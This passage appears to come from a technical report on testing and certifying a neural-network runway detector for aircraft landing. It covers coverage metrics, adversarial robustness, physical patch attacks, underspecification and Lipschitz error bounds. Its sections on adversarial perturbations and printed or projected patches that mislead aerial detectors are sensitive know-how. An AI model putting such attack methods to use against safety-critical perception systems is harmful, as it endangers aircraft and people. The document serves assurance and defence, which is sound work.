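Software testers have adapted the cells of parameter coverage to a space that a neural network learns from the images themselves. They use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also pushes each latent variable toward a standard bell curve. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, define manifold combination coverage on this basis:

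1. Train the autoencoder on the training images.
2. Cut the range of each latent variable into sections of equal probability. With three sections, the cuts are at −0.43 and 0.43.
3. Encode every test image and note the section in which each variable falls.
4. Count how many of the possible combinations of sections occur.

For handwritten digits, Byun and Rayadurgam used eight latent variables with three sections each, giving 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. A large test set with all ten digits covered 83.6% of these combinations. Test sets with only one digit covered between 14% and 30%, so the score reflected the lack of variety.

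Covering every combination of sections quickly becomes impossible, as it does with operating parameters. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) puts the full number at around 10⁸¹ for several datasets. The paper's method, which has the same name, instead counts single sections, pairs or larger groups. A runway detector with 30 latent variables, each divided into ten sections, would have 43,500 pairs to cover. A version of the earlier recipe based on the prime number 31 covers them with 961 lists of latent values.

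Dola and colleagues also ignore latent variables that hardly change with the image. They discard test images that a separate detector judges to be unlike the training data, and those whose latent values are very improbable. A developer can set the limit on improbability, and can include rarer images in the domain to be covered when the system is critical.

The worked example uses small pictures of simple shapes that differ in position, size, rotation and outline. The autoencoder has ten latent variables, five of which carry no information. Dividing each of the other five into four sections gives 20 single sections to cover. One of the four test images is entirely black, so the filter removes it. The remaining three could cover at most 15 sections but cover only 11 of the 20, for a score of 55%. The decoder can turn latent values back into pictures, and two more images generated this way cover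 the nine missing sections.

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) built a test generator, CIT4DNN, on the same principle. It selects combinations of latent sections, including rare ones, and decodes them into images. Dola's doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, reports that the generated tests cover 100% of the required combinations.

Generated images also need correct labels. Byun and Rayadurgam generated about 300,000 digits with a decoder that takes the intended digit as an input, and collected 1,000 that a classifier got wrong. Inspection found that only 663 of these were valid failures, and the rest were mislabelled or too confusing for a person to read. This problem is harder for a runway detector, because the decoder would have to supply the pixel positions of four corners as well as a believable image. The LARD generator avoids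 the problem by starting from the aircraft's position.

### Do higher scores mean more faults found?

A coverage score is useful to a safety case if test sets with higher scores expose more of a network's faults. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) examined whether they do, using seven networks and six sets of images. For many subsets of the images, it compared the coverage score with the fault detection rate, which is the share of faults the subset exposed.

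The score was strongly related to the fault detection rate, but the shape of the relationship varied widely between networks and was usually far from a straight line. A score of 80% might mean that a test set detects most of the faults in one network but far fewer in another. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues therefore reject the raw score as a substitute for the fault detection rate. Instead, they use each network's training data to fit a curve that predicts the rate for a new test set.

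| Score used for the prediction | Lowest R² between predicted and actual rates | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution coverage | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 0.09 |

R² is the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. Surprise coverage measures how far the test images lie from the training images in the network's internal representation, relative to the distance between classes. The mutation score comes from making many slightly damaged copies of the network and counting how many the test set exposes.

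An R² of 0.90 is good for comparing test sets, but an average error of 0.18 is large for a safety argument. If the curve predicts that a test set finds 80% of the faults, the true figure could easily be 62%. The best of the three predictors is also not a measure of coverage.

*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler score, the average distance of test images from the centre of their class in the network's last hidden layer. Across 129 damaged copies of three image classifiers, this score had a correlation of 0.87 with the mutation score, compared with 0.25 for distance-based surprise coverage. Surprise coverage did well in the earlier study, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared scores with faults in the original networks, while Vekariya and colleagues compared them with damage introduced before training. The new score also works only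 for networks that sort images into classes, so someone would have to adapt it for a runway detector that outputs corner positions.

### What a learned score leaves out

If no test image covers a particular combination of operating parameters, such as a distance and roll, an engineer can arrange a flight or render a scene to fill the gap. The engineer can't tell what to fly or render when the empty combination is "section 3 of variable 7 with section 1 of variable 12". Dola and colleagues accept that latent variables need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, but argue that the score is still informative because the variables together capture the variety of the training data. This addresses the statistical worry but doesn't help an applicant who has to trace test data back to the ODD, although decoding the empty combination into a picture may give a hint.

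The more serious objection is that the training images may lack some conditions. If none of them shows snow, nothing in training leads the autoencoder to develop a variable for snow. The encoder will still assign latent values to a snowy picture, as it does for any input, or the filter will discard the picture as unlike the training data. Either way, a test set without snow can score 100%. The score measures completeness relative to the training data, whereas EASA asks about completeness relative to the ODD.

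Small but important details can disappear in the same way. With the camera assumed earlier, a runway three kilometres long, seen from 5.5 kilometres away, occupies roughly a hundred of about a million pixels. Errors in those pixels add little to the total error of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the whole image, so its latent variables may describe the fields and sky in detail but hardly describe the runway.

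The score also depends on the encoder and its settings. Byun and Rayadurgam call their choice of eight variables and three sections arbitrary. Dola and colleagues found that the number of uninformative variables differs considerably between types of autoencoder, and they set the threshold for discarding these variables by inspecting the data. They report that the method distinguishes varied from monotonous test sets with any of the autoencoders they tried. This supports using the method to compare two test sets under one fixed encoder, but a regulator could not set a pass mark such as 95% without also prescribing the encoder.

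### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, introduced by *DeepXplore* (2017), is the share of a network's artificial neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. It is analogous to counting which lines of a program have run. It measures activity inside the network under test, while the learned representations above describe the images. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, point out that people who use neuron coverage implicitly assume that more of it makes a better test set.

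Byun and Rayadurgam's digits experiment provides evidence against that assumption. The full test set reached 73.5% neuron coverage, and each test set with only one digit reached 73.3% or 73.4%, so leaving out nine of the ten digits barely lowered the score.

Invalid images can raise neuron coverage. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined images from three tools that generate tests for neural networks. On average, they judged 42% of the images invalid because these did not resemble the training data. In one network with 52 neurons, 100 valid images activated 36 neurons, or 69%. Adding 100 invalid images raised this to 42 neurons, or 81%, without testing anything the network would meet in use.

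*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) attributes the weakness of neuron coverage to its comparison with program code. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but neurons produce continuous values, work together in layers and can affect the result even when they count as inactive. The paper instead measures how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, and reports that this measure tracks the diversity of test sets and their ability to reveal errors. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cite several studies that found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the number of faults detected. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, still lists the link between coverage of a network's internals and the aims of testing as an open problem.

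### Trials on aviation data

EASA's research project MLEAP tested methods for assessing completeness and representativeness on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft from photographs, and keeping drones from colliding with other aircraft. Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis carried out the project, testing the methods first on simple datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation data. Their final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), does not necessarily express EASA's views.

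The methods produced usable results for tables of numbers and for images, but no helpful ones for the speech representations. The team dismissed few methods outright, but most had not been designed to measure completeness or representativeness and gave no direct figure for either. The team had identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties, and no method isolated even a few of them. All the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and require rigorous expert analysis.

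This caution applies to the plots that EASA's concept paper suggests, which show data along the two or three directions of greatest variation (principal components). If runway images vary in 30 directions, two very different images can appear at the same point on such a plot, and a region that looks full may be mostly empty.

The MLEAP team recommends using the ODD to decide in advance which data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to decide where to adjust the dataset. For a runway detector, engineers would first collect images for each required cell, then look for what the images with the largest errors have in common, such as a taxiway beside the runway. They would then collect more images with that feature, even if no operating parameter describes it.

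## Failures inside a fully covered domain

A runway detector can pass a test with full parameter coverage and still fail in service for several reasons. Someone may have altered the image to cause the error. The scene may have changed in a way that no operating parameter describes. Or the detector may fail only at a particular combination of three or more listed parameters, which a test covering every pair can miss.

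| Cause | Example for the runway detector | Would more images chosen by the same six parameters reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Tiny changes to the pixel values move the predicted corners onto a taxiway | Almost never, because such changes hardly ever arise by chance |
| Unmodelled factor | Glare, a dirty lens, worn markings or a new background hides or imitates the runway | Only if some of the images happen to contain it |
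| Interaction of listed parameters | The detector fails only far out, well to one side and steeply banked | Yes, once the test set includes that combination |

### Combinations that pair coverage skips

Failures caused by interactions between parameters are the easiest of these to deal with, because an engineer can list every combination in advance. The six parameters of the running example form 20 groups of three, and each group has 1,000 combinations of intervals. A set of 121 images that covers every combination of two parameters' intervals covers at most 12% of these 20,000 three-parameter combinations.

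The method that produced the 121 images puts the six parameters in intervals *a*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b* and so on. It can also cover larger groups of parameters. Adding a third number *c*, multiplied by 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in turn, gives 11³ = 1,331 images. Any three of the six intervals then determine *a*, *b* and *c*, so these images cover every combination of intervals for any three parameters.

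| Size of the groups to cover | Combinations | Images that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two parameters | 1,500 | 121 |
| Three | 20,000 | 1,331 |
| Four | 150,000 | 14,641 |
| Five | 600,000 | 161,051 |
| All six | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

LARD has more than 2,200 synthetic test images, and a designed set of that size would be more than enough to cover groups of three parameters.

An applicant who covers only pairwise combinations of parameter intervals is more likely to miss a narrow failure than a broad one. A set of 121 images will probably miss a failure confined to one interval each of distance, lateral angle and roll. If the failure extends over three neighbouring intervals of each parameter, at least nine images will have a distance and lateral angle in the failure range, and usually two or three of those will also have a roll in that range.

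In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that most of the failures they studied in conventional software depended on one or two conditions, and none on more than six. This is encouraging for a domain with six parameters, but the programs they studied test explicit conditions in their code, and a trained network has no such conditions.

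Yaw, pitch and roll are likely to interact, since together they determine how a runway looks. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) rotated three-dimensional models of everyday objects in front of a virtual camera. Image classifiers that recognised the objects in their usual poses were wrong on 97% of all possible poses. This supports parameter coverage for a runway detector, because the six parameters record pose, and an engineer who tests across them will find such failures.

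A detector's behaviour need not change at the limits that an engineer writes into the ODD. Newer evidence for this comes from LARD 2.0, in which Bougacha and colleagues vary the permitted roll with distance, from 30° to either side beyond 4,500 metres down to 10° within 2,500 metres. They also labelled runways seen from slightly outside the permitted ranges, 8,178 of them in the test images. A detector trained to mark only runways within the ranges still marked 4,632 of these. A detector trained on both sorts found 7,808, but its score on the permitted approaches alone fell from 0.70 to 0.63, because there the benchmark counts the extra runways as false alarms.

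### Why tiny changes can add up

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) set out the definition that researchers have since used. An attack on an image *x* is a change *δ* that makes the network misclassify *x* + *δ* and is no larger than a limit *ε*, the perturbation budget. The most common measure of size is the largest change to any single colour value. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value may change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

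Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly both unchanged and after any change within the budget. For a runway detector, an error would be a predicted corner that is too far from its true position.

A simplified network shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose the network multiplies each of *n* colour values by either +*w* or −*w* and adds the results to get a score. If every colour value changes by *ε* in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the score moves by about *εw*√*n*. If all the changes move the score in the same direction, it moves by *εwn*, which is √*n* times as far. A LARD 2.0 image has 3,145,728 colour values, so coordinated changes have about 1,774 times the effect of random noise of the same size.

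Real networks are more complicated, and Salvatore and colleagues list this near-linear behaviour as only one of several proposed explanations. But the calculation explains why testing with noise cannot replace testing with attacks. A detector can tolerate far more sensor noise than it will ever encounter and still fail on a much smaller change that an attacker has chosen.

### Robustness scores in 2026

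RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. The scores below are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with an attack budget of 8/255. Each dated row gives the most robust entry of that year.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Best of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
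| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In April 2026 the list had no entries from after 2024. Its scores are upper limits, since a stronger attack may find errors that earlier ones missed. One defence from 2021 scored 71.28% until another attack reduced its score to 64.20%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) produced the leading entry, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their best network needed.

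People also scored about 90% in a small trial on the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some changes within the budget altered what the picture showed, so that "horse", for example, no longer fitted an image that had originally shown a horse. The benchmark still counted any answer other than the original label as an error. This scoring explains part of the gap between 74% and 100%, but not the part between 74% and 90%.

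Larger images with more classes are harder to classify robustly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on ImageNet, the best of four leading robust networks scored 79.7% on unaltered images and 62.3% under attack, with an attack budget of only 4/255.

Reznik and colleagues also tested whether these networks draw the boundaries between classes where people do. They generated 1,008 images, each of which two robust networks confidently classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because every choice matched exactly one of the two networks. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. These networks agreed with people on 67.3% of choices,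 while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. Training against small changes evidently leaves larger differences from human vision in place.

Defending a network against attack also tends to make it less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended networks with undefended ones. The 30 defended ImageNet networks averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack and 73.1% on unaltered images, which is 8.5 percentage points below the same architectures with ordinary training. If an undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, the defended one makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 15% of all images. An applicant who hardens a runway detector against attacks that may never happen could therefore make ordinary landings less safe.

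### Whether adversarial inputs are unavoidable

Some theorems suggest that no amount of training could remove adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) considers points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Most of such a sphere's surface lies close to any line that cuts it in half, so even a small region of errors is near almost every point. The paper proves that, for a given error rate, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error has an upper bound proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions.

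On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, two random points are usually about 1.41 apart. If a classifier errs on 1% of the surface, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises this limit only to about 0.21. Even a classifier that rarely errs on such data therefore has an error close to nearly every point it classifies correctly.

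Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced the sphere with the cube of all possible images, in which each colour value lies between 0 and 1. Their theorem mainly assumes that the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to a given class, and that there is a limit on how densely the images of that class are concentrated at any point. A random image of the class is then very likely to be misclassified or to have a misclassified image nearby. The higher the density limit, the larger the change to the image that must be allowed for this result to hold.

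The usual reply is that real images may not meet these assumptions. Camera images occupy a tiny part of the cube. If they had only the 26 to 43 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet, they would fill no volume, their density would be unbounded, and the second theorem would guarantee nothing. Sensor noise gives them some volume, but very little. The sphere theorem also weakens in fewer dimensions. On a 30-dimensional sphere, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.4 instead of 0.10.

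A second reason for doubt is that both theorems apply to every classifier, including human vision. Tiny changes rarely fool people, so either people make almost no errors on natural images or natural images differ from the data in the theorems.

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the networks instead. They studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with at least 90% confidence. In an undefended CIFAR-10 network, this set has about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, while the set of natural photographs of a class has around 20. The network confidently labels an enormous range of meaningless patterns as cats, and this set fills so much of the space that it passes close to every picture of a dog.

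They support this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when it has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072 dimensions. However, a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3, so the model shows the direction of the effect but not its full size. Stronger evidence comes from 18 trained networks, where robust accuracy rose as the dimension of these sets fell. If this account is right, adversarial inputs result from how current networks divide the space of images, and a better network could have far fewer of them.

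### Safety or security

Safety engineers deal mainly with accidents and malfunctions, and security engineers with deliberate harm. EASA's concept paper covers the two separately, with one chapter on safety assessment, another on information security, and a separate scale for deciding which security objectives apply. But EASA also asks for adversarial tests of the trained network, so an applicant has to deal with adversarial inputs whether they are classed as a safety problem or a security problem.

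The main argument for treating attackers separately is that they can deliberately cause failures that would rarely happen by accident. Suppose a detector errs on one image in a million within a cell. In ordinary flying, the camera will seldom capture one of those images, but an attacker who finds one may be able to present it on every approach. No failure rate measured on a random sample covers that case, because the attacker does not choose images at random.

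Digital attacks fit well in a security argument because an attacker has to change the pixel values between the camera and the network, and the manufacturer can protect that connection as it protects other data on board. The altered images also lie outside the camera image set.

A pattern on the ground enters through the lens, so the resulting picture is one the camera can produce, and the operational design domain may well permit it. If a printed sheet can hide an object from a detector, a solar farm or a freshly painted car park might confuse one by accident. A safety case has to cover that possibility even if security engineers handle deliberate attacks.

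### Attacks on aviation images

Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, tested a network that estimates the six approach parameters from an image. They trained it on pairs of ordinary and altered images, then attacked LARD images with seven digital methods and measured the network's average error on the parameters.

| Test images | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack |
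|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (2,221 images) | 19.5% | 21.4% |
| Real landings (103 images) | 26.3% | 29.0% |

The increase is small, and Li and colleagues report that competing methods lost considerably more accuracy. But they used the same attack methods in training and testing, so the result does not show how well the network would perform against an unfamiliar attack. A more awkward finding for an applicant is that moving from synthetic to real images, with no attack, raised the error by 6.8 percentage points, several times as much as the attacks did. All eight competing methods also did worse on real images, by 7.8 to 10 points. Different approach angles and distances may explain some of the difference.

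Physical tests have given mixed results. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility and eVTOL Aircraft* (2026), which deals mainly with electric air taxis, is one of several works to warn that printed patches and projected light can mislead the detectors on aircraft. But in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), printed patches in a desert were "entirely ineffective" against overhead detectors, although such patches had worked in easier conditions.

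Four years later, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) did find an effect. Patches on car roofs reduced an overhead detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Patches around the car had worked best in digital tests, but roof patches worked better outdoors. A purely digital test can therefore rank physical threats in the wrong order.

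Neither experiment used a runway. Woo and Lee's roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. It would appear about four pixels wide and less than one pixel high if it lay flat at the start of a runway and were seen from 280 metres, the shortest distance in LARD 2.0. The results for cars show that physical attacks on aerial detectors are possible, but those results are weak evidence about a camera viewing the ground at a shallow angle from kilometres away.

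### What the parameters leave out

Glare, dirt on the lens, worn markings, blur, noise and changes in brightness can all occur without an attacker. Blur, noise and brightness changes can sharply reduce a vision network's accuracy, according to the air taxi survey, while all six operating parameters stay the same. Sahu and Carlan include a class of defect for this situation, in which data are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, but still within the operational design domain (ODD).

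Ordinary dataset preparation can hide these conditions. Bougacha and colleagues planned about 30,000 images from each of their five sources but ended up with about 110,000 in total, roughly a quarter fewer than planned. They removed views from below the ground and other rendering errors, as well as runways with heavily degraded or missing markings. Removing those runways was reasonable because the defects were often faults in the satellite pictures and precise labels need visible markings. But the remaining images include few badly worn runways, and a detector's parameter coverage on those images does not show this gap.

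More thorough testing on the same kind of data may not help, because several networks can pass the same test for different reasons. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained groups of networks on the same data with the same method, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks' scores were almost the same on ordinary test images but differed much more on images with added distortions or from a type of camera absent from the training data.

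This problem is called underspecification. The training data and test scores do not determine which of many possible solutions the network learns. One runway detector might rely on the white stripes at the threshold, and another on the contrast between asphalt and grass. Both could pass in every one of the million cells, but only the first might still work in a dry summer, when the grass turns pale. An applicant who trains both cannot use the test results to choose between them.

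The LARD 2.0 benchmark offers newer evidence from runway images, though its eleven detectors differ in their training data rather than their random seeds. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector on all five image sources, five on a single source each, and five on all but one source. None of the last five had a better average score than the detector trained on all five sources, which suggests that every source contributed something the others lacked.

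How well a detector coped with an unfamiliar source depended on what it had learned from:

- Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps did reasonably well on each other's images, since both services lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, but less well on the more three-dimensional sources.
- Google Earth, which adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite pictures, produced the best of the detectors trained on one source.
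- The detectors that left out one source came close to the full one, even on images from the missing source.

The last finding matters most for an applicant. The detectors were tested on airports and an image source that were both absent from their training data. The camera on a real aircraft is in effect a sixth source, so a detector that handled one missing source gives some reason to expect that it will handle another. But all five sources show clear weather, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that the detector will handle rain on the lens.

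### Subgroups that an average conceals

Even when a test set contains an unmodelled factor, the overall score may hide its effect. Suppose 2% of the test images show worn markings, and the detector errs on 40% of these and on 0.1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 0.9%. If the worn runways are spread across the cells, no single cell stands out, and nobody looks for the cause because the markings haven't been labelled.

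*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays did much better on patients who already had a chest drain, which treats the condition, than on those who did not. Patients in the untreated subgroup most needed a diagnosis. The original labels recorded only whether the lung had collapsed, so the researchers had to add labels for drains to see the difference.

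*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of general-purpose AI models, shows how much a model's average score can differ from its reliability. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family is based on a question that at least one leading model got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on weak spots.

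The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

The result for repeated tries does not apply to a runway detector, which normally gives the same output for the same image, whereas these models generate text and may answer the same question differently each time. The result for variants is more relevant. In the exam, models that could solve a task often failed on another version that a person would consider equally easy, and a cell also contains many close variants of the image that an engineer has tested.

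### Whether a list of parameters can be complete

Each such failure suggests adding a parameter, such as the wear of the markings or the dirt on the lens. The list of parameters would be complete for a given detector if, for every combination of values, the detector were either right on all the images or wrong on all of them. One test image could then represent every image with the same values, although a cell would still contain a range of values.

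An engineer can easily show that a parameter list is incomplete by finding two images with identical parameter values, one that the detector gets right and one that it gets wrong. The five renderings of each LARD 2.0 approach are a ready source of such pairs. Showing that the list is complete is much harder, because it requires showing that no such pair exists among all the images the camera might deliver. A thousand failed searches make the list more credible but don't prove it complete, and they are weak evidence if they all used the same simulator or the same airports.

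A list of all the pixel values is certain to be complete, since the detector receives nothing else. It is useless for coverage, because the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. Shorter lists leave something out, and each added parameter with ten intervals multiplies the number of cells by ten.

A simulator draws each picture from a finite set of settings, so its developers can list everything that affects a simulated image. But the simulator may not reproduce everything that matters in real images. The detector trained only on X-Plane pictures, for which such a list exists, did poorly on the same approaches drawn by other software.

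Engineers can still look for missing parameters in a sensible order by examining failures, comparing image sources and asking pilots what makes runways hard to see. Sahu and Carlan propose a similar cycle, in which engineers use each measure of data quality to guide their search for new test images. They accept that many inputs will remain untested however often engineers repeat the cycle, and recommend a filter that checks the component in operation.

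## What one tested image says about its neighbours

A finite test set can support a claim about untested images if the detector's error changes slowly between similar images. Partition testing relies on the uniformity hypothesis, the stronger assumption that one correct answer in a cell of the partition proves the detector is right throughout that cell. If engineers know only how fast the error can change, they can still calculate how closely to space their tests.

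### From a grid of tests to a guarantee

A function has a Lipschitz bound *K* if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most *K* times the distance between those inputs. For a runway detector, the inputs can be the operating parameters and the output can be the error, such as the distance in metres between the aircraft's true position and the position that software calculates from the detected runway. A guarantee then follows from three premises:

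1. The error changes by at most *K* for each unit of change in the parameters.
2. Every point in the domain lies within a distance *r* of a tested point.
3. No error in the test exceeds *a*.

Every untested point lies within *r* of a tested point, where the error is at most *a*. Moving between the two adds at most *Kr* to the error, so the error is at most *a* + *Kr* everywhere. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) proves this result for vehicles that steer by camera. Its version needs slightly less than a full Lipschitz bound, because it compares each point only with a nearby data point.

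As an invented example, suppose the tolerance is 5 metres, the worst tested error is 3 metres and *K* is 0.05 metres of error per metre of distance. The remaining 2 metres of tolerance allow an *r* of 40 metres, so each test covers 80 metres of the approach. The approach in LARD 2.0 runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway, so its 5,720 metres need 72 test points. For comparison, Bougacha and colleagues planned 30 images per runway from each image source, at random positions.

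Those 72 points vary only in distance. A grid with the same resolution in all six parameters has 72⁶ points, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹. This count treats the full range of each parameter as 5,720 metres and assumes that *K* applies to whichever parameter changes most. If each parameter can instead add its own 0.05 metres per metre, the 2-metre allowance has to be split among all six, and the grid needs 429 points per parameter, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ in all.

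The result is very sensitive to *K*:

| *K* (metres of error per metre) | Largest *r* | Test points along one parameter | Test points in all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 m | 715 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.05 | 40 m | 72 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.005 | 400 m | 8 | 262,144 |

A test set with one image in each of a million cells divides the approach into ten intervals of 572 metres. If each image lies at the centre of its cell, *r* is 286 metres, and a *K* of 0.05 guarantees only that the error stays below 17.3 metres. An image at the edge of a cell also counts towards parameter coverage, but it can double *r* and raise the limit to 31.6 metres. The million cells would guarantee a limit of 5 metres only if the images were central and *K* were no more than about 0.007.

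If the detector steers the aircraft, its errors also affect how far the aircraft strays from the tested points. Suppose the autopilot would stay within 20 metres of a tested point if it knew its position perfectly, and each metre of error can take it up to 2 metres farther away. With an error of *e* metres, the aircraft can be up to 20 + 2*e* metres from a tested point, where the error can be as large as 3 + 0.05 × (20 + 2*e*) metres. The error equals this limit at about 4.4 metres, which is within the tolerance. With a *K* of 0.5, the limit is always larger than *e*, so the calculation doesn't bound the error. Dean and colleagues use this kind of calculation to design controllers that keep a vehicle close to its data.

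### Where the image changes abruptly

The first premise requires the scene to change smoothly as the aircraft moves, and the network's response to change smoothly with the images. Dean and colleagues assume both. They concede that one of their methods, which matches features in a new image with those in stored images, may not be smooth when the matching fails.

With the LARD 2.0 camera, a turn of about 0.065° shifts the centre of the scene by one pixel. A pixel at the edge of a shadow can therefore go from dark to bright in a very small turn. Larger features can also appear or vanish over a short distance:

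- **Occlusion:** A building or a parked aircraft hides part of the runway until the line of sight clears it.
- **Glare:** The sun's disc is only about half a degree wide, so a small turn can bring it into the frame and reduce the contrast of the whole image.
- **Markings:** A painted stripe 1.8 metres wide fills one pixel at about 1,600 metres. Farther away it blends into the asphalt, and a detector that relies on such stripes may behave differently once they become distinct.

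A pixel averages the light from a small area, so its brightness seldom changes discontinuously. A finite *K* may still exist, but it has to be as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, so one abrupt change would determine the spacing of the whole grid.

Engineers can avoid this by using a different *K* for each part of the domain. If the slope reaches 0.5 only within a 200-metre stretch where the stripes appear, about 25 points cover that stretch and about 70 cover the rest, compared with 715 for a *K* of 0.5 throughout. But engineers have to know where the steep stretch is, and its location may differ for another runway or sun angle.

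### When other conditions vary too

The derivation also assumes that the parameters determine the error. The five renderings of each LARD 2.0 approach have identical parameters, so the distance between them is zero, and any Lipschitz bound would require the detector to make the same error on all five. If the errors differ, the assumption fails and no value of *K* is large enough, however smooth the detector is within each source.

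One repair is to add a term for everything the parameters leave out. If changing the surroundings, light and paint while the aircraft stays in place can change the error by at most *b*, then the error is at most *a* + *Kr* + *b*. If *b* is 1 metre, only 1 metre remains for *Kr*, and the distance grid needs 143 points instead of 72. If *b* is more than 2 metres, no grid is fine enough. But to estimate *b*, we have to limit the effect of conditions that nobody has fully listed.

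Another fix is to turn those conditions into parameters. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) do this for simulated robots in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*. Their car steers among five obstacles using small camera images, and the network receives the obstacles' positions along with each image. They trained the network on 250,000 examples, and their planner keeps the car inside a trusted domain around the data. This works in a simulator, where every setting is known, but not at a real airport. Each added parameter would also make the grid another 72 times larger.

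Label errors matter too. Bougacha and colleagues found that the coordinates of the same runway corner often differ by a few metres between image sources, enough to make a label unusable. They therefore calibrated a separate set of runway coordinates for each source. Without this calibration, the measured *a* could be wrong by about as much as the 5-metre tolerance.

### Why a measured slope is not a bound

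Engineers rarely know *K* in advance. They can estimate it by testing pairs of nearby points, dividing each difference in error by the distance between the points, and taking the largest result. This estimate never exceeds the true maximum, but it may be too low because the steepest place may lie between the samples.

Suppose the error is 3 metres almost everywhere, but in one place it rises to 9 metres over 10 metres and falls back over the next 10. Tests spaced 80 metres apart have a one-in-four chance of landing on this spike. If they miss it, every measured slope is zero, while the true maximum is 0.6. With six parameters, a test grid has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting a spike that spans a quarter of the spacing in each direction.

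Dean and colleagues calculate a safety margin for the estimate. They measure the slope from one data point to many samples around it, with every location within *ε* of a sample. If the steepest slope occurs at least *τ* away from the data point, then

true slope ≤ measured slope × (1 + *ε*/*τ*) + *L* × *ε*/*τ*

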